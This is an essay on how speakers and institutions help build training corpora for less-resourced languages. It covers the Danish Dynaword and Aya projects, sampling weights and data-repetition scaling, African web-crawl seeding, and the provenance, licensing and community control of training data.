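Archives and ministries have little everyday language. Radio phone-ins, recorded conversations and interviews with older people contain jokes, advice, gossip and dialect, and include people who seldom write. Someone has to transcribe this speech first. At around 150 words a minute, 100 hours of talk gives about 900,000 words, or somewhat over a million tokens. Automatic transcription makes this little work in widely spoken languages, but it tends to work worst in languages with little recorded and transcribed speech to train on.

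Common Corpus includes transcripts of 2.06 million YouTube videos. Enevoldsen and colleagues report that about 70% of that text is in English. They exclude automatic transcripts from their own collection but accept human ones, such as transcripts of speeches in the Danish parliament. Human transcripts are more reliable, but parliamentary speeches are much more formal than a phone-in.

Local websites have the most recent informal writing, from recipes to football forums. BigScience's volunteers showed that local people can pick such sites out of an existing crawl. An openly licensed collection such as Common Corpus has to leave most of them out, partly because a licence notice on a blog may apply only to one photo. A web crawl is therefore still the better source of present-day everyday writing, and a model trained only on Common Corpus would miss a lot of it.

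### A national corpus that keeps growing

Most corpora are released once and then become dated, but Danish Dynaword, which Enevoldsen and colleagues started, continually accepts new sources from companies, public bodies, universities and individuals. Each source needs a description, a licence that others can check and, where possible, a script that rebuilds the data. Dynaword grew out of a billion-word corpus that *The Danish Gigaword Project* (2020) calls "a labour of love" by two immigrants who thought Denmark ought to have one.

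According to its Hugging Face page, *Danish Dynaword* grew from 1.85 billion tokens in an early release to 6.78 billion in version 1.2.14. It includes dialect texts from Bornholm and South Jutland, but it has too many legal documents and few social media posts. It is also still much smaller than crawl-based corpora, which offer roughly 26 billion tokens of Danish.

Dynaword's builders ran one of the few experiments that separate the effect of the choice of sources from the effect of the amount of text. They trained some copies of a one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on the older Gigaword corpus and others on a sample of Dynaword of the same size, and compared their perplexity on held-out Danish texts. Perplexity is the exponential of the average −log p from the training objective, so a lower value means better predictions. The table shows how much lower it was with Dynaword, both for a model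 already pretrained on Google's data and for one trained from scratch.

| Test text | Continued pretraining | Training from scratch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fiction | 8.5% | 33% |
| South Jutland dialect | 4.3% | 34% |
| Regional news | 1.2% | 14% |
| Sentences from a grammar treebank | 1.2% | 12% |
| National news from 2025 | 0.9% | 14% |
| Wikipedia articles from 2025 | −0.7% | 3.7% |

With the amount of text held equal, choosing better sources helped most with fiction and dialect and barely mattered for Wikipedia, which supports the case for varied sources. But the gains were much smaller for the model that Google had already pretrained, which is the more realistic case for most model builders. The comparison was also with an older curated corpus, not with crawled text, and a model that predicts dialect spelling well may still know little about the people who speak it.

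### When there is little print to collect

Danish has a literary archive, a parliament and a government website that lists language data. Tamang, which more than a million people speak in Nepal, has far less text online. The Kathmandu Post's *KU info lab leads efforts to digitise and preserve Nepal’s indigenous languages* (2026) reports that a laboratory at Kathmandu University trained a translation system on more than 100,000 matching sentences in Nepali, Tamang and English. *Trilingual machine translation of Tamang language made public* (Baral, 2026) adds that the Tamang National Library took part and that the text covers farming, health, education, tourism and the media.

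At 10 to 20 tokens per sentence, the Tamang side comes to one or two million tokens. That can support a translation system but is very little for pretraining. The subjects also suit public services better than stories or rituals.

Manuscripts could add older material. Sultan (2026), in *Centre to use AI to digitise and preserve over one crore ancient*, reports that India's Ministry of Culture plans to use AI to decipher and digitise more than ten million of them. For most languages, manuscripts have the same drawback as the old newspapers, because they were written long ago by few people.

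### Sampling weights

A corpus of one or two million tokens would disappear in a training run of trillions if the training program drew text in proportion to its size. Developers can change this with sampling weights, which set the share of training examples that come from each language. A common rule gives language i, with nᵢ tokens, the share

pᵢ = nᵢᵃ / Σⱼ nⱼᵃ,

where a is a number between 0 and 1. At a = 1 each language gets its natural share, and at a = 0 all languages get the same share.

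Suppose three languages have 1,000 million, 100 million and 1 million tokens, and the model trains on 1,101 million tokens in total. Raising each count, in millions, to the power a = 0.3 gives about 7.94, 3.98 and 1, which add up to 12.92. The smallest language therefore gets 1/12.92, or 7.7%, of the training tokens. That is about 85 million tokens from a corpus of 1 million, so the model trains on the whole corpus about 85 times.

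| a | Largest language | Middle language | Smallest language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90.8%, read once | 9.1%, read once | 0.1%, read once |
| 0.3 | 61.5%, read 0.7 times | 30.8%, read 3.4 times | 7.7%, read 85 times |
| 0 | 33.3%, read 0.4 times | 33.3%, read 3.7 times | 33.3%, read 367 times |

The choice of the sampling exponent a can matter more than years of collecting text. Common Corpus has about 2,800 times as much English as Basque, but at a = 0.3 a model would train on only about 11 times as much English as Basque.

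### How often can a model reread the same text?

Eighty-five passes through the same text are probably too many. An older rule of thumb put the limit at about four, but it came from experiments that repeated the entire training set. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, tested the more usual case, where a small corpus is repeated while the rest of the text is new. In more than 2,000 training runs, they mixed limited amounts of German, French, Swahili or specialised text with plentiful other text. The best number of repetitions rose with the length of training and reached 15 to 20.

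The number of repetitions is r = h·D_total / D_target, where h is the small corpus's share of training, D_total is the length of the run and D_target is the size of the small corpus. With too many repetitions, the model began to predict unseen German worse. This happened at about the same r whether the cause was a high share or a small corpus. Sedova and colleagues model the value of repeated text as

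D_T = D_target · (1 + r₁(1 − e^(−(r−1)/r₁))),

where D_T is the amount of new text that the repeated text is worth, and r₁ controls how fast the benefit fades. If r₁ were 10, for example, 20 readings would be worth about 9.5 readings' worth of new text, and 85 readings only 11.

In the three-language example, a cap of 20 readings would give the smallest language 20 million tokens, or 1.8% of the run. Setting a to about 0.54 has almost the same effect.

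These limits come from models with at most 805 million parameters. Larger models overfitted sooner, though their best predictions were still better than those of smaller models. For 50 million tokens of German, the best share fell from 9.5% in the smallest model to 1.9% in one five times as large. Many real corpora have fewer than 50 million tokens. The Nahuatl collection in *Corpora deduplication or duplication in Natural Language Processing of few resourced languages* (2026), for example, has about 6.6 million words.

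Prediction of unseen text may also be the wrong measure for cultural content that a model needs to memorise, such as the date of a festival or the words of a song. A model that has overfitted to repeated text may still have memorised such details.

Sedova and colleagues compared small sets of the best English pages with larger, slightly worse ones. After 30 billion tokens of training, a model trained repeatedly on the top 1% of pages had a higher loss (2.80) than one trained on the next 9% (2.33). A curator who accepts only the best texts in a small language may therefore leave a model with too little training data.

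### Do languages compete or help each other?

Other languages can make up for some of the missing text. Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026), in *Mix, Don't Tune*, trained models on 200 million tokens of Arabic, with and without English. Adding English improved the prediction of Arabic as much as having two to three times the Arabic text would have. On school science questions in Arabic, the gain was equivalent to having 2 to 13 times the Arabic text. Without English, a model with 1.43 billion parameters scored barely above chance. The best share of Arabic was 33% for a 380-million-parameter model and 10% for the 1.43-billion-parameter model.

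English text helped here partly because it covers school science, and the questions were machine-translated from an English test. It couldn't have helped in the same way with questions about a custom that people describe only in Arabic.

A model that learns many languages also has to fit them all into the same parameters. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality the "curse of multilinguality". *ATLAS* (2025) describes it with two terms in the loss for each language:

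A·K^φ / N^α and B·K^ψ / D^β.

Here K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the amount of data. The other letters are constants that the researchers fit to models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. If φ is positive, doubling the number of languages requires 2^(φ/α) times as many parameters to keep the first term the same. If ψ is negative, training on text in one language improves the model in the others, so each language needs less text of its own than it would alone.

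Adapting an existing model poses a similar problem, since training on new text can make it forget old skills. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025) therefore mixed some of the original English text and code back in when training on Swedish.

### Curation for a 20-trillion-token dataset

In *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset*, DatologyAI (2026) argues that much of the curse of multilinguality comes from bad data rather than too few parameters. The company paired English with each of 13 other languages and trained three 3-billion-parameter models for each pair: one on ordinary web corpora, one with only the English half curated, and one with both halves curated. Each model was trained on 60 billion tokens, half in each language, so the differences between them do not come from the amount of text.

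Curating only the English half of the data improved results in the other language in 12 of 13 language pairs, all except Bengali, by 3.9% on average. Languages closer to English tended to gain more. Tailoring the curation to each language raised the gain to as much as 16.9%. These gains are relative, so 16.9% would lift a score of 40% to about 47%. Curating the other language also improved English results in 12 of 13 pairs, by 1.2% on average.

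In a longer run of one trillion tokens, DatologyAI gave the 13 languages only 7.75% of the text overall, raising their share from 5% at the start to 20% near the end. That comes to about 6 billion tokens per language. The models matched or beat several open models that used 4 to 10 times as much computation.

The bilingual experiment is good evidence that quality matters at a fixed amount of text. The comparison was demanding because the "uncurated" text came from FineWeb2 and a similar English corpus, both already filtered. But the company sells data curation, so it has an interest in the result. Its method also uses models to rephrase existing pages, so the gains do not come from selection alone.

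None of the three tests measures culture. MMLU covers academic and professional subjects, ARC covers school science, and Belebele tests reading comprehension on the same passages in every language. A filter that preferred textbook prose could raise all three scores while removing folk tales and family gossip. DatologyAI chose or trained models suited to each language to filter, group and rephrase text. Community-sourced projects leave more of the curation decisions to people who speak the language.

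## Who is the community, and what does it do?

People call a corpus "community-sourced" when speakers of the language have done anything from suggesting a website to deciding who may train on a text. Speakers can contribute in five ways:

- propose sources, as volunteers did at BigScience's hackathons
- supply text that they hold, as Danish companies and public bodies do for Dynaword
- label or check text, as volunteers did for CommonLID
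- write new text
- decide what goes into the corpus and how others may use it

Most projects ask speakers to propose, supply or check text. Few let them decide how developers use it.

Who volunteers matters more when volunteers write text than when they suggest sources. A student who proposes a newspaper's website adds text by its reporters and letter writers, so it makes little difference whether the student is typical. But if the student writes every example in a language, a model trained on those examples learns one person's views and phrasing.

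Organisers tend to find volunteers through existing networks. The best known in Africa is Masakhane, a grassroots network of language-technology researchers that started in 2019 and whose name means "we build together" in isiZulu. *The First WMDQS-Masakhane LangID Hackathon* (Ortiz Suarez, 2025) describes an online event in June 2025 at which the Common Crawl Foundation and two partners worked with Masakhane to label African-language text. *AfrIFact* (2026), a fact-checking dataset in ten African languages, recruited native speakers through an African AI community, with other native speakers to oversee them. Linguists were preferred, followed by people who had worked on similar projects. This is a sensible way to get careful labels, but it draws on a small and highly educated group.

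### Proposing websites for African languages

AfirkaLLM, a project of the Data Science for Social Impact laboratory in Pretoria, is the clearest recent case of speakers proposing sources. The project is building datasets and models for 40 African languages. The laboratory reports that 85 contributors in 19 countries first compiled 700 web addresses in 34 languages, which Common Crawl used as seeds for its crawl. The next crawl had 343,000 more African-language pages than the one before. Setswana pages grew by 279%, Sango pages by 259% and Luganda pages by 160%.

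The laboratory credits its seeding campaign for this growth, but the crawl as a whole also grew, from 2.16 billion pages in December 2025 (Vaughan and Nagel, 2025, *December 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available*) to 2.30 billion in January 2026 (Purdue RCAC). The laboratory places the jump in late 2025, but its figures match the January crawl. The number of African-language pages in each crawl can be calculated from the reported share and increase.

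| | December 2025 | January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All pages | 2.16 billion | 2.30 billion |
| Pages in African languages | about 0.97 million | about 1.31 million |
| Share in African languages | about 0.045% | 0.057% |

If African-language pages had grown only in proportion to the crawl, there would have been about 63,000 more of them, so the larger crawl explains less than a fifth of the increase. Another 138,000 or so look like recovery from a low month, since they only brought African languages back to their previous record share. The January share was 18.5% above that record, which accounts for the remaining 205,000 or so pages.

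Common Crawl's own volunteers had also supplied seeds, nearly seven times as many as the African campaign. But these were for languages all over the world and had been added since October 2024, so they don't obviously explain a jump in a single month.

A general turn towards African websites seems unlikely. According to Common Crawl, sites with African country endings such as .ng and .za made up 0.63% of pages in 2025 and 0.61% in early 2026. This is only a rough check because many African sites use .com, but it suggests that the growth was specific to certain languages or sites, which fits the seeding explanation.

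The laboratory's other figures are harder to interpret. It reports that the crawl collected 28.75 million pages from 15,561 domains, a "38-fold expansion in African domains". Dividing 15,561 by 38 gives about 410, so the 700 addresses may have been on some 400 domains, with the crawler following links to the rest. But the whole January crawl had only 1.31 million pages labelled as African languages. Even if all of them came from those domains, more than 95% of the pages collected there were in other languages or mislabelled, and many were evidently English pages that the crawler reached through links from African-language sites.

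The seeding probably caused a good part of the growth, especially in Setswana and Sango, since a 6% larger crawl can't by itself explain a near-quadrupling of a language's pages. But page counts for small languages fluctuate, because one large news site can double them. Common Crawl publishes an index of every page, so anyone could test the claim by counting how many of the new pages were on seeded domains or one link away from them, and by comparing the 34 seeded languages with unseeded African languages. The comparison would only work for the 28 or so African languages that Common Crawl labels.

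### From new pages to a corpus

A page that the crawler labels as being in an African language may be in another language, so the laboratory filtered the crawl again. From a shortlist of 892,000 pages, it kept only the 109,062 (12%) on which two language identifiers, GlotLID and the Africa-focused AfroLID, agreed.

Requiring both programs to agree removes many false positives, because a wrong page gets through only if both make the same mistake. It also removes some genuine pages. If each program recognises 80% of the genuine pages and their mistakes are independent, both recognise only 64%. Their mistakes probably overlap, because both were trained on some of the same kinds of text, but some of the 783,000 rejected pages were probably still in an African language. People chose the seeds, and software then selected the pages.

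The pages that passed make up about 1% of the laboratory's merged collection of 10.2 million documents. To build a larger pool, the laboratory combined this work with existing open corpora, including FineWeb2, HPLT and Wikipedia. It removed about 9 million documents that were too short and 1 million exact duplicates from the 26.6 million raw documents, leaving 16.5 million documents with 18.6 billion tokens.

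Other teams had already collected most of the final text automatically, and the campaign supplied very little of it. The campaign may still matter a great deal for a particular language. A few thousand new pages would add little to the Afrikaans in the pool, but they could be most of the text that exists in Sango.

Afrikaans and Kiswahili make up about half of the pool, and five languages hold two-thirds. Of the 256 languages, 173 have fewer than a million tokens each and together account for 0.1% of the pool. Eighty-six have fewer than 10,000 tokens, about as much as one long magazine article, which is too little for a model to learn to write in a language, whatever the sampling weights.

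The laboratory published this account on 3 October 2026 as the first of four parts and promised the other three, including the results of its training experiment, within days. Two months later, the other parts do not appear to have come out, so nobody outside the project can yet tell whether the added pages improved a model.

The nearest published training work is *AfriqueLLM* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which continued pretraining existing models on 26 billion tokens for 20 African languages. It tested how the data mix and the choice of base model affect the outcome, so it can't show what a seeding campaign adds.

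### Pooling what researchers and institutions already have

In Southeast Asia, volunteers have mostly made existing datasets easier to find and use. *SEACrowd* (2024) presents a hub of standardised text, speech and image datasets covering nearly 1,000 of the region's languages, along with tests of AI models on 36 of them. Contributors wrote datasheets, which describe each dataset's contents, origin and licence, and dataloaders, short programs that convert each dataset to a common format. In 2025, the initiative's members turned to collecting images of everyday life and culture in the region.

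This saves researchers a lot of searching and is probably the easiest way to help many languages at once. But a dataloader adds no new text. Much of the material is labelled data for tasks such as translation or sentiment analysis, and a typical dataset of that kind is far too small to matter for pretraining. Writing a dataloader also takes programming skill, which limits who can join.

Latam-GPT, the main Latin American effort, relies on institutions more than on individual volunteers. Chile's national AI centre, CENIA, leads the project, and universities, libraries, public bodies and other organisations across the region take part. The project gathered more than eight terabytes of text, about five times the size of ROOTS, before presenting its first model in February 2026. The text is mostly in Spanish and Portuguese, and the organisers plan to add indigenous languages later.

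Institutions can supply much more text than volunteers can, because one agreement with a library may cover a whole archive. The institution then acts for everyone whose words are in the archive. A national library can document what Chilean publishers printed, but it has no particular standing to speak for the Mapuche communities that appear in its books. If a project collects Spanish and Portuguese text first, its corpus can still contain a lot of local culture, but mostly as people describe it in the languages of the state and the press.

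### Writing new text: the Aya Dataset

Cohere's non-profit research arm ran Aya, a year-long project that asked volunteers to write prompts and answers. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus et al., 2024) reports that 2,997 registered users in 119 countries produced 204,114 prompt-answer pairs in 65 languages.

The Aya Dataset is instruction data, not pretraining text, and *Aya Model* (2024) describes its use in post-training. It is therefore evidence only of what community-written examples do at that stage, although people often cite it as evidence for community-built corpora.

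Volunteers signed up on a website and chose the languages they knew well. They could then write a prompt and an answer from scratch, edit an existing pair, or rate other people's edits. The pairs available for editing included about a million machine-translated ones, which also gave newcomers examples of what an instruction looks like. The final dataset consists of 138,844 original pairs and 65,270 edited ones. An edit counted only if it changed at least five characters, and a language needed at least 50 contributions to be included.

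The organisers asked for examples from people's own language, history, literature and region. Some contributions fit this request, such as a question in Igbo about how people celebrate the new yam festival and one in Persian about how many nests the pigeon tower at Meybod has. Others could have come from anywhere, such as a Tamil contributor's question about what artificial intelligence is.

Contributors earned two points for an original pair and up to three for an edit, and a public leaderboard listed their totals. Halfway through, the organisers added a quality score based on other contributors' ratings and advised people to expand short answers into full sentences or paragraphs. Both the number of contributions and the length of answers rose. Longer answers may make a model more helpful, but in many places people would naturally answer a question about a dish in one short sentence, so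 the scoring system affected how they wrote.

Peer review is also weaker in languages with few contributors, because it requires a second person. One volunteer did all the writing and editing in Zulu, and another did all of it in Sindhi. In 12 languages, the five most active people contributed everything. The median language had 15 contributors.

Well-meant contributions weren't always usable either. One person submitted 3,684 examples in English, Somali and Arabic by cutting passages in two, using the first half as the prompt and the second as the answer. Those examples contain no instruction, so they are a small amount of pretraining text and don't belong in an instruction dataset.

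### Who volunteers

The most common objection to community sourcing is that the volunteers don't represent the community. They tend to be young, educated, urban and online, while some of the people who know most about rituals, farming or oral history are none of these.

Singh and colleagues collected unusually good figures on Aya's users. More than two-thirds were between 18 and 35, and 68.1% were men and 28.5% women. Only 6.6% named a dialect they knew, though most large languages have several. The researchers didn't report users' education or whether they lived in cities. The project required an account on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers and programmers, so it was unlikely to attract many older people. The organisers noticed the problem and let people sign in with Google accounts. They also made the site work on phones, which 46% of users relied on.

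African languages received 27.4% of all contributions to Aya, although they made up only 14 of the 101 languages it originally planned to cover. The plan included 42 European languages, but languages from Europe, Latin America and everywhere else outside Africa and Asia together received 13.8% of contributions. Malagasy had the most examples of any language in the dataset, with 14,597. Singh and colleagues suggest that speakers of poorly served languages may have felt more reason to take part, but do not know why some groups stayed motivated.

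One reply to the objection is that web text is not a representative sample either. It has much the same bias, and nobody asks its writers whether they know the culture they write about. This reply seems right for proposing sources, where a volunteer only has to know of a good local website. It works less well for Aya's Zulu examples. More than ten million people speak Zulu as a first language, and they surely disagree about weddings, religion and how to address an elder. A dataset by one author can't show any of that disagreement.

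Projects could ask several people the same question and keep all the answers, including conflicting ones. They could also record each contributor's age, region and background, so that developers at least know whose view they have. Both take more volunteers, which small languages already have trouble finding. Aya's contributors were active for five days on average.

Some contributors may not be native speakers of the language. *Aya Model* describes the examples as the work of native speakers, but Singh and colleagues required only fluency, and English was a second language for 95 of the 130 people who contributed in it. Common Crawl's *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025) lists 42 languages in which volunteers had proposed websites that a native speaker still needed to check. They include Achinese and Chokwe, but also Japanese, Polish and Russian.

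### Pay and credit

Most of these contributors are unpaid. Critics object that companies get valuable data from people in poorer countries, who may later pay to use the resulting product. Unpaid work also makes the first problem worse, because only people with spare time can do it.

The usual reward for contributors is credit. CommonLID's organisers offered their annotators authorship of the paper. *SEACrowd* thanks 23 people by name for datasheets and dataloaders, in addition to its long list of authors. Aya recognised contributors on a leaderboard. Authorship can help a student get a job or a doctoral place, but it is of little use to a farmer or a retired teacher, and a place on a leaderboard is of even less use.

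Paying people would probably widen the group, though paying per item could encourage the same padding as points. Projects tend to publish much less about pay than about countries and languages, so there is little evidence either way. Funding has at least grown. CLEAR Global's *Lessons from advancing African language AI and insights on data scaling* notes substantial increases in investment in African language AI, and the Gates Foundation funded the organisation's own project from September 2024 to March 2026.

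### Who decides

People can take part in a project without having power over the result. Sherry Arnstein, an American policy analyst, made this point about city planning in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). She classed consultation as tokenism when officials could listen to residents and then do as they liked. The same can happen when a laboratory invites speakers of a language to contribute but makes every later decision itself.

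Wolof, the most widely spoken language in Senegal, was not on Aya's original list. *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* (2026) recounts that it got into the dataset through GalsenAI, a Senegalese AI community with thousands of members. The developers of the Aya model then trained it on the other 64 languages. They apparently left Wolof out because the base model, which the volunteers had not chosen, was mT5, an older model whose 101 languages did not include Wolof.

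Yu and colleagues similarly left Wolof out of AfriqueLLM because it fell short of their minimum of 90 million tokens per language. This cut-off is reasonable from an engineering point of view, but volunteers can't easily write enough text to meet it. A hundred people writing 1,500 tokens a day each would need 600 days. ROOTS and FineWeb2 included Wolof because neither required nearly as much text.

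Some projects give speakers more say. BigScience let them add languages and set filters. Masakhane goes further because its members are researchers who can choose their own questions and build their own datasets and models. This is probably the best answer to the charge of tokenism, though it gives the power to researchers, who are a small part of any community.

Even these arrangements mostly cover what happens before release. Aya's organisers published the dataset under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use it, including commercially, so a volunteer who later objects to a particular product has no practical way to stop it.

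## How are origin, consent and control recorded?

Corpus builders keep provenance records of where a text came from, who made it, and what licence or consent allows its use. They may keep one record for a whole source, such as a newspaper, or one for each document. A volunteer who objects to a company's use of a text needs these records to show that the text is in the corpus and on what terms it was added.

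### What goes into a record

Linguists used to know their corpora well because they chose the texts by hand. Experts picked each text in the 100-million-word British National Corpus and sorted out the copyright, as Piktus, Akiki and colleagues recount in *The ROOTS Search Tool* (2023). But most builders of web corpora documented very little for years.

Two proposals from 2018 set out what a dataset's documentation should record. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman's data statements describe the language variety in a dataset, the people who spoke or wrote it, and the situation they were in. Timnit Gebru and colleagues' datasheets, modelled on those that come with electronic components, cover why someone made a dataset, how they collected it and who maintains it. The UW Tech Policy Lab's *Data Statements Guide III* (2024) sets out the third version of data statements. *Language Dataset Documentation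 Design* (McMillan-Major, 2023) studies what the designers of such documentation could learn from Deaf and Indigenous communities.

The BigScience Catalogue applied these ideas before anyone had collected the text. The table shows its main fields and what McMillan-Major and colleagues found in its first 192 entries.

| Field | What volunteers recorded | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language variety | Languages from a list, with a comment for dialect or mixed languages | 432 different labels, but little usable detail on dialect |
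| Location | Where the people who wrote or spoke the text mainly live | Anything from "worldwide" to a single region |
| Custodian | Name, type, location and contact details of whoever owns or manages the text | Missing for 24 entries |
| Licence | The licence or terms, or a best guess at whether training would respect the creators' wishes | Missing for 71 entries |
| Personal data | Names, identifying numbers, and sensitive facts such as health or religion | Present in more than half of entries, ruled out in 13% |

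Volunteers had to assume that a source contained personal data unless they had a good reason to think otherwise, such as that it was fiction. The gaps in the licence field are more worrying, because the volunteers were trying to find this information. Many sources don't publish their terms.

The location field let volunteers answer at any level of detail, so the organisers could not compare countries systematically and instead used the first place named in each entry. A single location may also be impossible to assign correctly to a national newspaper or a large forum, because one record covers writers from many regions.

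Records for individual documents could solve this, but they tend to hold less information. In ROOTS, Laurençon and colleagues gave every document a "text" field for its content and a "meta" field that was supposed to contain enough to trace it to its source. When Piktus and colleagues later built a search engine for the corpus, they found the metadata inconsistent and had web addresses only for pages from websites that volunteers had chosen. For other documents, including those from OSCAR, a reader can see which dataset a document belongs to but usually can't click through to the original page.

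Common Corpus, the openly licensed collection from Pleias, has more consistent records. Langlais and colleagues list fields for each document's licence, date, title, creator and language, along with an identifier that often links to the original. However, "creator" means the institution that published, collected or curated the document, so the field may name a library on a different continent from the author. A program fills in the language, and there is no field for place.

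### BigScience's plan for hosts and providers

Recording a licence achieves little unless someone has to act on it. *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) describes an international structure, designed as part of BigScience, that assigns this responsibility. Providers supply text, hosts store it and give access to it, and modelers train on it. A stewardship organisation coordinates them, with advice from lawyers and advocacy groups, and offers a standard agreement to providers who can't afford to draft their own.

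Suppose a Kenyan newspaper offers its archive for research only. It signs an agreement with a host, preferably one nearby with similar laws and customs. A university that wants to train a model then signs an agreement with the host. Each party has to pass on the conditions it received, so the university must accept the newspaper's restriction. The university may not share its copy, and may have to replace it with a fresh one after a set period. If a reader later asks the host to delete a letter that contains her address, the next copy will not include the letter. A model the university has already trained keeps whatever it learned from the letter.

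BigScience put only part of this into practice. Le Scao and colleagues report that there was too little time before training to set up the international organisation. The project asked some providers for explicit permission, including *Le Monde* and the managers of a large collection of scientific papers. It also kept sources separate until late in the processing, so that it could handle each as that source required, and released them separately. It could distribute 223 of the 498 datasets in ROOTS, or 45%, and researchers had to apply to study the rest. The governance arrangements ended with the workshop.

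Even the full design would not have obtained consent from most of the people whose words are in the corpus. Laurençon and colleagues concede that identifying the individual writers of crawled text and asking for their consent is almost impossible. Someone who posts on a forum has agreed at most to the forum's terms of use, which few people read.

Payment was another weak point. Participants with ties to Africa and Southeast Asia had warned about exploitation, and the design's eight values included a right to share in the financial and social benefits of one's language data. Yet the draft agreement between hosts and providers describes providers as institutions willing to license their data royalty-free for research. Providers could ask for processed versions of their data in return, which is useful to an archive but not to the people who wrote the text.

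### Open release or community control

The rule against sharing copies conflicts with another widely held idea of good practice, publishing the whole corpus under a permissive licence. Open release lets outsiders check a corpus. Volunteers could find mislabelled languages in web corpora only because the builders had given them access. Open release also helps developers in poorer countries, who can use the text without negotiating for it. But nobody can recall a text once people have downloaded it. Jernite and colleagues warn that copies containing personal information may circulate for years after the builders have removed it from the original.

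Open release also makes it easier for companies to profit from unpaid contributions, since those with the most computing power gain the most from a corpus that anyone may use. For Indigenous peoples, this resembles earlier cases of outsiders collecting their knowledge and profiting from it. Jernite and colleagues mention that some Indigenous communities have held back from Wikipedia because its licences would let others exploit what they shared.

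The best-known statement of the alternative is the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. They are meant to complement the FAIR principles, which aim to make scientific data easy to use by making it findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. CARE covers who decides how data is used and who gains from that use.

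Some communities have written these ideas into licences. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, releases data under its Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori concept of guardianship. Te Hiku regards itself as the guardian of the recordings, not their owner. People who want to use the data must ask permission, respect Māori customs, and make sure the benefits go back to Māori.

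The Nwulite Obodo licence, from the Data Science Law Lab at the University of Pretoria, relies less on individual permission. Users in Africa and other developing countries get terms close to those of an ordinary open licence, while users in richer countries must share some benefit with the community, in money or another form. The Esethu framework, which South African researchers tried out on a collection of isiXhosa speech, is similar and uses fees from outside companies to collect more data.

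Copyright law does not recognise this kind of collective control. Common Corpus, for example, includes 12.6 billion tokens of old New Zealand newspapers, mostly in English but with some articles in te reo Māori. Their copyright has expired, so anyone may train on them for any purpose. If a Māori speaker recorded the same stories for Te Hiku, a guardian could refuse permission to train on the recordings.

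Builders that accept only standard open licences will leave out text under a community licence, so their models will learn nothing from it. Communities that want to train their own models may find that acceptable, but it works against the hope that widely used models will cover more cultures. Community licences are also hard to enforce, because outsiders can rarely prove that a company trained a closed model on a particular text, and some countries allow text mining for research without permission. Finally, someone has to decide who speaks for the community. That is easier for a Māori broadcaster with close ties to its local tribes than for the speakers of Swahili, who live in several countries.

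The Coalition on Digital Impact (CODI), which campaigns for a multilingual internet, has tried to combine these concerns with technical ones. Its *Towards an equitable cultural and linguistic representation and participation* describes CODI's first step as defining a culturally relevant dataset and setting ethical standards for collecting, sharing and using one. The resulting Minimum Viable Dataset report came out in 2026. CODI's announcement of the report, *A New Framework to Help Every Language Thrive in AI*, says a language needs technical readiness, cultural representation and community governance together. It also says a model can translate a language without representing its speakers' culture.

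Under the working-group draft *MVD Progression Roadmap* (McNulty, 2026), a community would choose one of three targets: making its language searchable, building tools such as translation and speech recognition, or adapting a generative model. Each target has minimum requirements for data volume, the CARE principles and cultural quality, which the community would compare with what it already has. The final report may differ. The approach usefully treats consent as a requirement alongside data volume, but it is untested, and CODI has not yet turned it into a usable toolkit.

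### What auditors find

All these arrangements depend on accurate records, and the records are often poor. The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of researchers and lawyers, has carried out the largest checks. In its first audit, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023) traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their origins. On popular hosting sites, over 70% of the licences were missing, and error rates exceeded 50%. The correct licence was often stricter than the one listed. By going back to the original sources, the auditors reduced the share with no known licence to about 30%, so much of the information existed but was lost when people copied and repackaged the data.

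Most of these datasets were for post-training, so the percentages don't carry over to web corpora. Nearly all the datasets' creators were in richer countries, and Mahari noted that a Turkish dataset made mostly by people in the United States and China might contain nothing of cultural significance in Turkey. A later audit from 2024 covered nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets in 608 languages. The number of languages and countries represented had grown, but the relative share of poorly represented ones had not improved significantly since 2013. Fewer than a third of the datasets had restrictive licences themselves, but over 80% of the content across all the datasets came from sources that restricted commercial use.

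Websites' terms also change. Langlais and colleagues cite the initiative's 2024 estimate that terms of service restricted the crawling of 45% of C4, a widely used web corpus, and that websites had fully blocked crawlers from 5% of it. A page collected without objection in 2019 may therefore be off limits now, and if the record has no collection date, readers can't tell from it which terms applied.

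Mistakes about rights can undo years of work. The developer of GEITje, a Dutch model, withdrew it after complaints about the corpus behind it.

Pleias did more checking than most. Where a library had not already established that a book or newspaper was out of copyright, Langlais and colleagues applied rules of their own:

- For authors from outside the United States, they required 70 years since the author's death, and looked up missing dates in Wikidata.
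- For American authors, they required 95 years since publication.
- For newspapers and works with no identifiable author, they used a cut-off of 1884. This allows for an author who lived another 70 years after publication and a further 70 years of copyright, or 140 years before 2024.

These rights checks are a sensible way to stay within the law, but they can affect cultural coverage. A writer who died in 1930 passes if Wikidata has a date of death, but if nobody has documented an equally old writer, the 1884 rule excludes everything they published in the twentieth century. The rules probably favour authors from countries with well-staffed libraries and active Wikidata volunteers.

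None of this involves consent, either. About 57% of Common Corpus is public domain text, which can be used without permission and whose authors are mostly dead.

### The European Union's public summaries

Developers of commercial models usually publish far less about their data. Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required anyone who puts a new general-purpose model on the European market to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. Developers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to publish theirs. The Commission gained the power to enforce this requirement, including with fines, on 2 August 2026.

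Developers must name the large public datasets they used, say whether they used licensed, user or synthetic data, and explain how they dealt with copyright and illegal content. For text they scraped themselves, they must list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content (smaller companies can list fewer). This list is useful because a crawl may cover millions of domains, so a local newspaper with a big archive could well be on it. If the newspaper isn't listed, its publisher can't tell whether the developer skipped the site or took too little to report.

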